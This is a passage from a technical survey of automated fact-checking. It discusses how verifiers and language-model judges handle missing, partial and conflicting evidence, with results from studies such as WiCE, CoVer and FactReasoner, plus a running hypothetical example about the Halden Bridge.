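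Min and colleagues also searched the wider web for evidence of 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people. They found support for 3, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia didn't mention. This suggests that claims without support in Wikipedia were rarely true in this domain, although a failed web search doesn't prove that the other 27 were false.

The automated version of the metric has less evidence to use because it reads only five passages from the person's page. In a sample of 30 errors by one such verifier, 70% involved retrieved passages with no direct evidence for or against the claim. A verifier often needs the whole page to conclude that an actor wasn't in a film.

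### Refuting claims without counter-evidence

An encyclopedia's contents are fairly predictable, but misinformation often concerns things that no reliable source has had reason to discuss, which makes missing evidence harder to interpret. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, give the example of a claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. If this were true, credible outlets would probably have reported it. But before fact-checkers took up the claim, nobody had published an article saying that vaccine production would *not* kill sharks. The fact-checkers refuted it by tracing it to the premise that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and showing that the premise was false.

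Glockner and colleagues examined how PolitiFact and Snopes, two fact-checking organisations, had dealt with 100 such claims. They set aside 25 that depended on things like doctored images or scam websites, and sorted the other 75 by the main strategy used:

| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's reasoning or source material did not support it | 35 |
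| Found evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 |
| Traced it to a source that isn't credible, such as satire | 14 |
| Noted that no trusted evidence supports it | 5 |
| Relied entirely on expert statements | 1 |

An automated verifier that compares a claim with search results can use only the second strategy, which accounts for 27% of the claims. The most common strategy requires knowing where the claim came from. For example, a tax law with no mention of "spying" on bank accounts doesn't contradict the claim that the government will spy on them. The law becomes useful once a fact-checker establishes that the claimant was relying on it. Even then, the fact-checker has shown only that the claim is baseless, not that it is false. Under the definitions used here, many of these claims would be unverifiable, though a newspaper would reasonably call them false. Only five refutations rested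 mainly on the absence of evidence, so professionals seldom relied on a closed-world argument alone.

The same difference in standards can arise with language-model judges. In Pavlíček and colleagues' control test, the judge left 15 claims undecided. For four of them, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators had marked these four claims refuted, but the judge's stated reason for not deciding was that the passages had no information about the event itself.

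Once a fact-check is published, a search can find it and return it as counter-evidence. A system tested on old claims may then appear to perform well because it retrieves the fact-check itself. Glockner and colleagues surveyed the existing datasets of real-world misinformation and found that every one either contained evidence leaked from fact-checks or lacked enough evidence to refute its claims.

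### Taking evidence away

A direct way to test whether a verifier notices missing evidence is to remove some. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) trained three small language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) on each of three datasets: FEVER; HoVer, whose claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles; and VitaminC, which is built around factual edits to Wikipedia. They took claims that all three models judged correctly and deleted either a sentence or a phrase, such as a date, a number or an adverb, from the evidence. Human annotators then decided whether the remaining text was enough. Deleting "in 1932" from "The Halden Bridge, a work of the engineer Ada Lund, opened in 1932" would make it insufficient for our original claim.

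In 1,000 cases where all three models treated the shortened evidence as sufficient, the annotators found it insufficient in 430. In another 1,000 where all three models said that information was missing, the annotators agreed in 972. The models were therefore usually right when they abstained together, but their confidence was a poor sign that the evidence was complete. (The sample had equal numbers of cases where the models agreed on "sufficient", agreed on "insufficient" and disagreed, so 43% is not an overall error rate.)

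The models detected 63% of the cases where a necessary date was missing, but only 21% of those where a necessary adverbial phrase was missing. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models were relying on patterns in the wording of claims or on facts learned in earlier training. Adding examples with deleted evidence to the training data raised BERT's macro-F1 for recognising whether evidence was sufficient from 58 to 75 on the HoVer cases. Its score on the ordinary HoVer test rose by about one point.

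Larger models did not remove the problem. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) studied question answering rather than claim verification, and separated cases by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did very well when the text was sufficient, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Smaller models such as Mistral 3 and Gemma 2 often abstained or made things up even when the text was sufficient. A low score can therefore come from inadequate retrieved text or from the model's poor use of it, so the two have to be measured separately.

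### Related evidence is harder than no evidence

A training example labelled "not enough information" still needs something in the evidence field, and the choice affects what a verifier learns. The dataset's builder can use a marker saying that there is no evidence, an unrelated passage, or a passage on the right subject that doesn't settle the claim.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained verifiers on one kind of example and tested them on others, using scientific claims from the SciFact dataset. A verifier trained with empty-evidence markers had an F1 score of 1.000 for the "not enough information" label when the test used the same markers, and 0.000 when the test used related but insufficient passages. This happened in all fifteen training runs, across three types of model, because the verifiers had learned to recognise an empty field.

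Training on unrelated passages was only slightly better. On 54 related passages that human annotators had confirmed were insufficient, the resulting verifier classified 22% correctly and marked 57% as supporting the claim. It had apparently learned to detect a change of subject. Training on a mixture of five kinds of example raised the share classified correctly to 92%.

Qiu and colleagues also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Given only instructions, it recognised 96% of the 54 cases, partly because it overused the label "not enough information", choosing it for 45% of a test set in which the correct share was 34.5%. After fine-tuning on empty-evidence markers alone, it recognised about 1%. Fine-tuning on the full mixture raised this to 86% and also made the model much better at identifying refuted claims.

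Pavlíček and colleagues got a similar result without any special training. When their system searched the small FEVER collection, it correctly returned "not enough information" for 24 of the 34 claims with that label. When it searched all of FEVER's Wikipedia text, it was right on only 6. Across FEVER and the adversarial Wikipedia set, 65 claims had this label, and for 39 of them the small collection contained nothing about the claim's subject. The full text supplied related pages, and the judge usually treated them as enough to settle the claim. The few wrong labels in FEVER are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

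One remedy is to decide separately whether the evidence is sufficient. *MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) collected 195 short videos with a claim about each, and labelled the evidence for 59 of them insufficient. It gives the example of genuine flood footage attributed to the wrong city and year. The footage is highly relevant because it confirms a flood, but it can't establish where or when the flood happened. The system adds one piece of evidence at a time until a language model judges the set sufficient, and returns "insufficient" if it runs out of candidates. It recognised nearly twice the share of insufficient cases that the same search did when it had to give a verdict from whatever it had found. Its overall macro-F1 was 0.510 with an average of 4.5 pieces of evidence, about the same as the 0.518 it achieved with nearly 28.

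## When the evidence covers only part of a claim

Evidence often settles one part of a claim but not another. If the only evidence is "The Halden Bridge opened in 1932," then the claim that the bridge opened in 1932 and was designed by Ada Lund is supported on the date but not on the designer. Min and colleagues broke down sentences written by ChatGPT and found that they contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

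A scheme can fail the whole claim, label it "partially supported", or split it into one claim about the date and one about the designer and judge each. A partial label also needs a numeric value. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) scores a contest for systems that answer questions with citations, counting full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. The table applies the 0.5 to the bridge claim, first alone and then in an answer with one other claim, which is atomic and fully supported.

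| Treatment | Bridge claim alone | With one other supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the whole claim | 0 / 1 = 0% | 1 / 2 = 50% |
| Partial label worth half | 0.5 / 1 = 50% | 1.5 / 2 = 75% |
| Split and judge each part | 1 / 2 = 50% | 2 / 3 = 67% |

The last two rows differ in the right-hand column because splitting makes the bridge sentence count twice. They would also differ if the bridge claim had three parts and the evidence confirmed two. Splitting would then give 67% for the claim alone, while the partial label would still give 50%.

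Some systems split a claim into parts but still fail the whole claim if one part fails. In one prompt, *CLATTER* (2025) instructs a language model to judge each component separately and to call the claim "not supported" if any component is neutral or contradicted. The bridge claim would score 0, but the output would show that it failed because of the component about the designer.

### The case for a partial label

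*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) checked sentences from Wikipedia against the web articles they cite. GPT-3.5 split each sentence into sub-claims, three on average, and crowd workers labelled each sub-claim supported, partially supported or not supported. A rule then labelled the whole sentence supported if all its sub-claims were supported, not supported if none had any support, and partially supported otherwise. Under this rule, the bridge claim would be partially supported, because the evidence supports only the date.

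| Label in the WiCE development set | Whole claims | Sub-claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 33.0% | 55.8% |
| Partially supported | 54.7% | 18.2% |
| Not supported | 12.3% | 25.9% |

A typical entailment dataset would label both lower rows "neutral". Two-thirds of the claims would then get the same label, and an editor couldn't tell a sentence with one unsourced detail from a sentence with no support. Partial support is probably less common in Wikipedia as a whole, because Kamoi and colleagues removed claims that an entailment model could easily confirm and kept only those that split into two to six parts.

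For FActScore, Min and colleagues split the text into atomic facts and gave each fact a two-way verdict. They rejected a partial label, arguing that its definition may be subjective, which can lead to low agreement between annotators. They also rejected failing every sentence that is only partly supported, because that ignores real differences in accuracy. In their illustration, one biography has 66.7% of its facts supported and another has 10.0%, yet a strict sentence-level score gives both zero.

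However, splitting doesn't eliminate partial support. In WiCE, 18.2% of the sub-claims were still only partially supported, and about a quarter of the words in them lacked support. An annotator with two labels would have to mark each of these as either supported or unsupported, which is also a subjective decision.

Studies differ in how closely annotators agree when they can label a claim as partially supported. The WiCE annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kamoi and colleagues call this reasonable, but they did not have the same claims labelled without the partial option, so we can't tell from this figure whether that option lowered agreement. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) checks whether reviewers' statements about a scientific paper agree with the paper. Two trained annotators using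 four labels, one of them "partially supported", reached a kappa of about 0.96 (on a similar scale) for 300 claims. People can therefore apply a partial label consistently, at least when they are trained and have detailed guidelines.

The boundary is still where most errors occur. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues compared the human labels with automated ones and found 29 disagreements, of which 20 involved "partially supported". Thakur and colleagues' results show how this can affect a score. Human judges and GPT-4o labelled the same 6,742 pairs of an answer sentence and a cited passage:

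| Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support | Average if partial = 0 | Average if partial = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2,752 | 1,652 | 2,338 | 41% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 3,110 | 2,421 | 1,211 | 46% | 64% |

Giving half credit widens the gap between GPT-4o and the human judges from 5 percentage points to 11, because GPT-4o often found partial support where the humans found none.

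### Two meanings of "partially supported"

In WiCE, a partially supported claim has some supported parts and some unsupported parts. Peerify defines partial support more broadly, as when the reviewed paper supports "only a qualified or incomplete version of the claim". The date-only evidence fits this definition, since "the bridge opened in 1932" is an incomplete version of the bridge claim. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues give an example of a qualified version, in which a reviewer writes that a method outperforms all baselines (the existing methods it is compared with) and the paper shows that it outperforms most of them.

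Under the definitions used here, that claim is contradicted, because one baseline that does as well or better makes "all" false. Splitting the sentence wouldn't help, since no part of it is true by itself, and the weaker claim that the evidence does support isn't one the reviewer made.

The WiCE label can also cover a contradiction. If the evidence is "Ada Lund's Halden Bridge opened in 1934," it supports the designer but contradicts the date, so the rule returns "partially supported" for a false claim. Someone who sees only this label can't tell whether the rest of the claim is unknown or wrong. A checker that uses a partial label should therefore look for contradictions first and use the label only when the rest of the claim is unverifiable.

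A judge that fails every claim with a missing detail can reject claims that the evidence supports. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested language-model judges on claims taken from the papers themselves, so "supported" was always the right answer. They examined 150 errors, and in 83 of them the judge had the correct passage but didn't label the claim "supported" because the passage didn't restate a fine detail, such as an exact count, word for word.

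### How splitting changes the verdict

Splitting a claim preserves its meaning only if the claim is equivalent to all its parts joined by "and", as *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) states. If c is equivalent to c₁ ∧ c₂, then evidence strictly entails c exactly when it entails both c₁ and c₂. The bridge claim meets this condition, so if the evidence supports both the date and the designer when they are checked separately, it also supports the whole claim.

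Under the loose definition of entailment, even splitting a claim perfectly can change the verdict. Suppose a verifier accepts anything that is at least 85% likely given the evidence, and the date and the designer are each 90% likely. Both parts pass, but if they are independent, the whole claim is only 81% likely and fails. With five such parts, the whole claim would be only 59% likely.

Many sentences don't meet the condition. For example, "Lorries under ten tonnes may cross the bridge at night" is not supported by evidence that lorries under five tonnes may. But a splitter might produce "Lorries may cross the bridge at night", which a verifier could easily accept because some lorries may. Splitting can also lose a causal link, as with the claim that a victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation.

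Medical advice is often conditional. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) calls a claim "incomplete" if splitting has distorted its meaning by removing a condition or modifier. In one example, a sentence says that *if* the tests are rare or uncommon, the doctors may recommend a specialist who knows such tests better. GPT-4o-mini, using FActScore's splitting prompt, turned this into three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and the doctors may suggest a specialist.

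The original sentence doesn't assert either of the first two claims, and the third is missing its condition. A verifier might reject the first two and accept the third, but none of those verdicts would show whether the advice was right.

Huang and colleagues wrote a splitting prompt that keeps conditions attached, and compared it with the methods from FActScore and VeriScore. They labelled the claims from three chatbot answers by hand:

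| Splitting method | Claims | Valid | Incomplete | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 14 (19%) | 17 (23%) | 18 (24%) |
| MedScore | 39 | 28 (72%) | 4 (10%) | 2 (5%) |
| VeriScore | 10 | 9 (90%) | 0 | 0 |

Three answers are a very small sample, but the differences are large. VeriScore's claims were the cleanest, partly because it extracted so few. It found nothing to check in about 15% of the full set of 300 answers, although nearly all of them should have contained something checkable, since they were rewritten versions of real doctors' advice. Redundant claims matter because they give one fact extra weight. If a splitter turned the bridge claim into "opened in 1932", "opened in the 1930s" and "designed by Lund", the evidence that covers only the date would support two of three claims instead of one of two.

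Splitting is much safer on encyclopedia prose. Kamoi and colleagues had workers check the splits of 700 Wikipedia sentences. For 92.3% of the sentences, the sub-claims covered everything in the original, and 97.7% of the sub-claims were faithful to the original sentence.

Splitting a claim can also improve the verdict. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a claim that a gene variant, APOE4, increases two processes in nerve cells, "causing" a certain type of neuron to degenerate. The evidence supports both increases but refutes the causal part. The verifier marked the whole sentence as supported and detected the error only when it checked the causal part separately.

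Kamoi and colleagues measured this benefit by scoring each sub-claim with an entailment classifier and combining the scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one score is low. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18, but an ordinary average of 0.5. They then calculated AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than an unsupported one. Guessing would give 50%. For a classifier trained only on WiCE, splitting claims raised AUROC from 82.0% to 88.0%. The gain was smaller for a classifier with more training, and on one of the other datasets a larger model did slightly worse with splitting.

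### True pieces in a misleading order

The links between sentences can also be lost. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tests an extreme case, in which every event in a text is true but the order is wrong. In one example, a man called Mike is violent before a breakup and Amy's outing with John. If the outing comes first, it appears to have provoked the violence.

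Zheng and colleagues built 1,303 test cases from summaries of books and television episodes. A language model listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new text presenting the shuffled order as the real one. FActScore's method, which checks each fact separately, had an AUROC of 50.45%, about the same as chance. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 64.23% when it compared the whole text with the source. Checking the whole text therefore works better, but still misses many of these errors. Zheng and colleagues also built DoveScore, which splits the text into facts but checks the order of events as well as each fact. It beat the existing methods that check parts separately by more than 8%.

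### Checking parts without removing them from the sentence

One way to keep the links is to judge the parts of a sentence while the verifier can still see all of it. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, do this with "elements", which are pairs of things that a sentence explicitly connects. The bridge claim has two: the bridge and 1932, and the bridge and Ada Lund. The elements form a small network, and its shape determines what happens next:

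1. If all the elements connect and no two things are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the whole sentence at once.
2. Otherwise, it judges each element, with the full sentence in view. One refuted element refutes the sentence, and the sentence is supported if every element is.
3. If some elements lack evidence, the system writes new claims about those parts, searches again, and judges the new claims.

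The bridge claim is simple enough for the first route. The prompt there calls for a verdict of "not enough evidence" when any part of a claim can't be verified, so the whole claim would get that verdict if the passage gave only the date.

Wang and colleagues compared this with other ways of dividing sentences, using GPT-4o-mini on a set of chatbot sentences. The table gives the share of each type of sentence that the verifier labelled correctly.

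| What the verifier judged | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 86% | 15% | 39% |
| Subject–relation–object triples | 61% | 29% | 69% |
| Elements, with the network | 87% | 25% | 48% |

Splitting sentences into triples made the verifier much better at noticing missing evidence, but the verifier also failed to recognise many supported sentences. The element method did slightly better than whole-sentence checking on supported sentences, and it gained less than triples did on the other two types. The elements alone don't explain this result, because without the network, average accuracy across the three labels was 44%, slightly below the 46% for whole sentences.

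On 2,468 sentences that both systems covered, ElementCheck averaged 57% across the three labels and VeriScore 52%. When "refuted" and "not enough evidence" counted as one label, the two scored about the same. The systems search differently, so the five-point gap on three labels isn't necessarily due to the elements.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* still splits sentences, but its prompt makes the model first identify how the parts are related. A separate checklist then tests whether the sub-claims express those relationships correctly.

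### Support spread over several passages

The part of a claim that one passage leaves out may be in another. If one passage dates the Halden Bridge to 1932 and a second names Lund as its designer, neither alone supports a claim that states both facts, but a checker that splits the claim can match each half to the passage that supports it.

Splitting doesn't help when the passages form a chain of reasoning. Consider the claim "The designer of the Halden Bridge turned 40 in the year it opened", with three passages:

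- **Passage A:** "The Halden Bridge opened in 1932."
- **Passage B:** "Ada Lund designed the Halden Bridge."
- **Passage C:** "The engineer Ada Lund was born in 1892."

Passage B identifies the designer as Lund, C gives Lund's year of birth as 1892, and A gives the year of the opening as 1932. Since 1932 − 1892 = 40, the three passages together entail the claim. If any one of them is missing, the claim is unverifiable, because we don't know when the opening was, who the designer was, or when Lund was born.

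A verifier that reads one passage at a time will return "unverifiable" three times. A common way to combine such results is to keep the highest support score, but all three scores are low, so the claim counts as a failure even though the passages together prove it. Splitting the claim into sub-claims doesn't help, because the useful sub-claims mention Lund, 1892 and 1932, which aren't in the claim and are known only after reading the passages.

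Claims often need more than one sentence of evidence. In WiCE, claims with full or partial support had an average of 3.1 supporting sentences, and even single sub-claims had 1.9. Annotators for *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) chose the sentences that together gave the strongest evidence for or against a sub-claim.

Kamoi and colleagues tested how a classifier performs when it sees more text at once. The classifier scored each piece of a cited article separately, and they kept the highest score. Their best classifier's F1 score on whole claims rose from 58.0 with single sentences to 72.1 with chunks of up to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words). Some of that gain probably came from context that made pronouns clear, rather than from combining facts. F1 rose further, to 78.0, when they gave the classifier the sentences that annotators had selected from anywhere in the article. It reached only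 72.9 when software chose the sentences, so most of the further gain depended on finding the right ones.

Cost is one reason to check passages one at a time. Systems in Thakur and colleagues' contest could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the judges read only the first. One answer cited three passages for a sentence about Taylor Swift's relationship with John Mayer. The human judge and GPT-4o both marked it partially supported based on the first passage. Neither considered the other two, which might have supported the rest. Thakur and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4o several passages at once, but they had the impression that it did better with one at a time.

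Combining passages also brings back the problem of mistaken identity, because the three passages entail the claim only if both mentions of Ada Lund refer to the same engineer.

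## When the evidence conflicts

Evidence can conflict in two ways, which *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls "evidence-level conflict" and "aggregation-level conflict". In the first, sources disagree about one fact, as when a local history dates the opening of the Halden Bridge to 1932 and a newspaper dates it to 1934. In the second, the sources agree, but different parts of the claim get opposite verdicts. For example, "Ada Lund's Halden Bridge opened in 1934" supports the part of our claim about the designer and contradicts the part about the date.

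Evidence can conflict because sources disagree or because it supports one part of a claim and refutes another. Both can happen with a single claim, such as a social media post's assertion that a new study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. A widely shared headline presents the study as vindicating opponents of the vaccines, while the journal and several epidemiologists explain that it shows no causal link. The claim also has two parts, that excess deaths rose and that vaccines caused the rise, and the evidence may support the first while refuting the second.

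The two kinds of conflict call for different verdicts. One contradicted part makes the bridge claim definitely false. When sources disagree about an opening date, at least one is wrong, but the checker doesn't yet know which.

### Which verdict to return

When sources disagree, the simplest option is to call the claim unverifiable, as VeriScore does. This is reasonable if the reader only wants to know whether the claim is safe to repeat, but it hides the difference between conflicting evidence and missing evidence.

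AVeriTeC instead has a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which covers more than disagreement between sources. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a politician claims that the USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. According to the evidence, emissions were 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. These figures can all be true, and the claim taken literally even looks supported, since emissions fell by 12% over the decade. The label is useful here as a warning that the politician may have chosen convenient years, which is different from telling readers that the sources disagree.

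Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) use a narrower rule in *VeriTrail*. Their system checks generated text against its source documents. It returns "inconclusive" only if the source is ambiguous or conflicting and favours neither "fully supported" nor "not fully supported". A claim with one supported part and one contradicted part is "not fully supported". The bridge claim would be inconclusive only if the local history and the newspaper were about equally convincing.

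Few claims meet this condition. At least one of the methods that Metropolitansky and Larson compared returned "inconclusive" for 4% of claims from book summaries and 8% of claims from answers about the news. They left these claims out of the main scores, but counting them all as correct, or all as incorrect, made little difference.

The remaining option is to decide which source to believe. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Evidence to Judgment* that the right response depends on why the documents disagree. One may be out of date or contain misinformation, or they may report conflicting opinions or research results. In some cases the reader needs a decisive correction, and in others a balanced summary.

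Choosing the newer source makes sense if the fact can change and the claim is about the present. If a 2010 survey counts 4,000 vehicles a day on the bridge and a 2025 survey counts 6,000, the newer figure should decide a claim about today's traffic, but not one about traffic in 2010. A newer source has no automatic advantage on the date the bridge opened, because that date can't change. A newspaper report from the day of the ceremony would probably be better evidence than a website written ninety years later.

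Choosing the better source makes sense if there is a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on the answer it gives. An official register of bridges might qualify. If two historians have read the same archive and disagree, picking one would hide a real dispute, so "conflicting" is the better verdict.

People can often tell these situations apart. Mishra and colleagues had seven reviewers sort candidate examples for a benchmark into five types, the three kinds of disagreement plus "no conflict" and "complementary information". The reviewers agreed on the type about 95% of the time. The finished benchmark has 736 examples, with 158 cases of outdated information, 109 of conflicting opinions or results, and 37 of misinformation. (These numbers don't show how common each type is on the web, because Mishra and colleagues selected examples to cover every type.)

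### Adding up the evidence on each side

Zhang and colleagues' system, also called CoVer, always labels a claim as either supported or refuted. A language model first classifies each passage as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant. It then gives the passage four scores between 0 and 1, for how directly it addresses the claim, how well details such as names and dates match, how reliable the source is, and how much factual content it has. The average of the four is the passage's weight. CoVer adds up the weights on each side and chooses the label with the larger total, or "refuted" if the totals are equal.

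Suppose the newspaper scores 0.9 on everything, while the local history scores 0.9 on everything except reliability, where it gets 0.5. Their weights are 0.9 and 0.8, so CoVer would reject 1932. If two websites with weights of 0.6 each then copy the date from the local history, the total for 1932 rises to 2.0 and CoVer would accept it, although nobody has found any new evidence.

Zhang and colleagues are aware that false stories can spread faster than corrections, and they criticise methods that count how often something appears. But CoVer adds up weights, so repetition still raises a side's total. It discards low-scoring passages only after using the totals to pick the winning side.

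Once a side has won, CoVer uses a language model to check whether that side's better passages entail the claim, contradict it or are insufficient. It returns "refuted" if they contradict the claim or are insufficient, and it makes one more check before returning "supported". It therefore cannot report that sources disagree or that evidence is missing.

That suits Zhang and colleagues' dataset, which has only two labels. It contains 33,686 posts from the social network X on which volunteers had written opposing notes. CoVer labelled 86.0% correctly, but about 81% of the posts have the label "refuted", so a program that always gave that answer would do nearly as well. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each label, was 64.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the disagreements weren't about facts, and the most common kind (33%) was about whether the post needed a note at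 all. CoVer did better on CONFACT, a set of claims with opposing evidence from the web, where its accuracy was 88–89%.

### FactReasoner: conflict as a probability

Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, use probability to weigh conflicting passages. Their system, FactReasoner, works as follows:

1. It splits a text into atomic claims and retrieves passages for each one.
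2. It represents every claim and every passage as a variable that is either true or false.
3. It gives each variable a starting probability. Claims start at 0.5, and passages from a reliable source start at a high value such as 0.99. A less trusted source can start lower.
4. A language model decides whether each passage entails a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The probability that the model assigns to its answer becomes the strength of a link between the two variables. One version of the system also links passages to each other.
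5. An algorithm combines the starting probabilities and the links into a final probability for each claim. The claim counts as supported if this is above 0.5.

Each link assigns a weight to the four possible combinations of true and false. For a link of strength *p*, the weights are:

| Passage | Claim | Weight if the passage entails the claim | Weight if the passage contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
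| True | True | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| True | False | 1 − *p* | *p* |
| False | True | *p* | *p* |
| False | False | *p* | *p* |

The last two rows have equal weights because a false passage is no evidence either way.

Marinescu and colleagues give a small case with one claim and two passages. Passage 1 entails the claim with strength 0.8, passage 2 contradicts it with strength 0.9, and both passages start at 0.99. To find how much each passage favours a true claim, we add up the cases where the passage is true and where it is false:

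- **If the claim is true**, passage 1 contributes 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8, and passage 2 contributes 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108. Their product is 0.0864.
- **If the claim is false**, passage 1 contributes 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206, and passage 2 contributes 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9. Their product is 0.1854.

The claim's starting probability of 0.5 multiplies both products and cancels out. The probability that the claim is true is therefore 0.0864 / (0.0864 + 0.1854), or about 0.32.

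A third passage can change this without mentioning the claim. If it contradicts passage 2, it makes passage 2 less credible and so weakens the case against the claim. The increase in the claim's probability depends heavily on the strength of the new link. At a strength of 0.9, the probability rises only to 0.41, and the claim still fails. At about 0.986, it reaches 0.59, the value Marinescu and colleagues report, and the claim passes.

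The same method applies to the disagreeing sources about the bridge. Suppose the local history entails the claim and the newspaper contradicts it, each with strength 0.9, and the two sources are not linked.

| Evidence | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| No relevant passages | 0.50 |
| Both sources start at 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Local history starts at 0.7, newspaper at 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Both start at 0.99, and two websites repeat the local history | 0.99 |

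The third row shows that FactReasoner can resolve a conflict by source quality if someone knows how far to trust each source. The last row has the same weakness as CoVer's totals, because the calculation treats the two websites as new evidence. FactReasoner removes duplicate passages, but it would probably keep a reworded copy. The first two rows have the same final probability, so someone who sees only that number can't tell evenly split evidence from no evidence.

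Marinescu and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 true claims, each with one passage that supports it and one piece of misinformation that contradicts it. They compared it with the prompts from FActScore and VeriScore, using three language models. The table shows the percentage of claims that each method classified as true.

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x22B | Granite 3.0 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
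| FActScore's prompt | 35% | 74% | 49% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 6% | 46% | 56% |
| FactReasoner, no links between passages | 88% | 83% | 61% |
| FactReasoner, with links between passages | 83% | 89% | 62% |

FactReasoner looks far better with the two larger models, but every claim in the test was true, so a program that always answered "true" would score 100%. The test also counted "inconclusive" as an error, although VeriScore's definitions make it the correct verdict when one passage supports a claim and another contradicts it.

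It is also unclear how FactReasoner identified which passage was right. If both passages start with the same probability, the claim is judged supported only if its link to the supporting passage is stronger than its link to the contradicting one. The language model may have scored the supporting link higher because it had already learned in training that the claim was true.

Links between passages made little difference on ordinary text. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the versions with and without links scored about the same, because most of the related passages contained the same information. Adding links also takes a lot of computation, since the number of pairs to check grows with the square of the number of passages.

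### Judges that pick a side

A language-model judge that has a "conflicting" label may still not use it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) measured how often judges return "supported" or "refuted" for claims that the dataset labels "conflicting". The title is Xu's name for this error.

One such claim is that "chain migration" lets a person bring dozens of relatives to the United States. According to the evidence, an immigrant can't directly sponsor an aunt, uncle or cousin. But a naturalised citizen can sponsor a parent, who can later sponsor the parent's own siblings. A panel of three judges labelled the claim "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.91.

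Xu used 285 AVeriTeC claims, of which 150 were labeled "conflicting", 35 "not enough evidence", and 100 either "supported" or "refuted". The judges received the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, so a failed search can't explain their errors. The prompt listed four situations that call for "conflicting", including claims with both true and false parts and claims that omit important context. It also included an instruction not to label such cases "refuted" and three worked examples, all with the answer "conflicting". Xu also tried a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four labels.

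The table shows how often each judge picked a side when the dataset's label called for neither.

| Judge | Conflicting claims, detailed prompt | Conflicting claims, neutral prompt | Claims without enough evidence, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |

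The neutral prompt is closer to what a developer might write without thinking much about conflict. Given that prompt, every judge picked a side on most of the conflicting claims. An intermediate prompt kept the definition of "conflicting" and the warning about "refuted" but dropped the list of situations and the examples. The two proprietary models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, did about as well with it as with the full prompt. The two open-weight models did much worse, and their error rates rose to 61.7% for gpt-oss-120b and 46.7% for Mistral Small 4.

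Detailed instructions may also make judges label claims "conflicting" when the evidence is one-sided. Xu's paper is inconsistent about this. According to one passage, the neutral prompt reduced these false labels, but according to another, the detailed prompt produced fewer. The first is more plausible, because a judge that rarely uses a label has few chances to misuse it. Mistral Small 4, which picked a side least often under the detailed prompt, also wrongly labelled 18% of the one-sided claims "conflicting", the highest rate of the four.

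Small differences between judges shouldn't be taken too seriously. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through a second hosting service with the same prompt and claims, it gave a different verdict on 22% of them. It picked a side on 38.8% of conflicting claims there, compared with 48.3% on the original service.

### Conflict compared with missing evidence

The judges also picked a side on claims without enough evidence, so the problem isn't limited to conflicting evidence. On AVeriTeC, all four did this less often than on conflicting claims, but the difference is uncertain for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Small 4 because only 35 claims lacked enough evidence.

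Xu repeated the test on 250 claims from VitaminC, making conflicts by joining a supporting passage to a refuting one. The judges picked a side on 24–38% of these conflicts. Three of the four judges picked a side more often when the evidence was insufficient, by 4 to 20 percentage points, and the fourth did so equally often. This is weaker evidence than the AVeriTeC result because many of the joined passages come from the same Wikipedia page before and after an edit, so choosing the later one may sometimes be correct.

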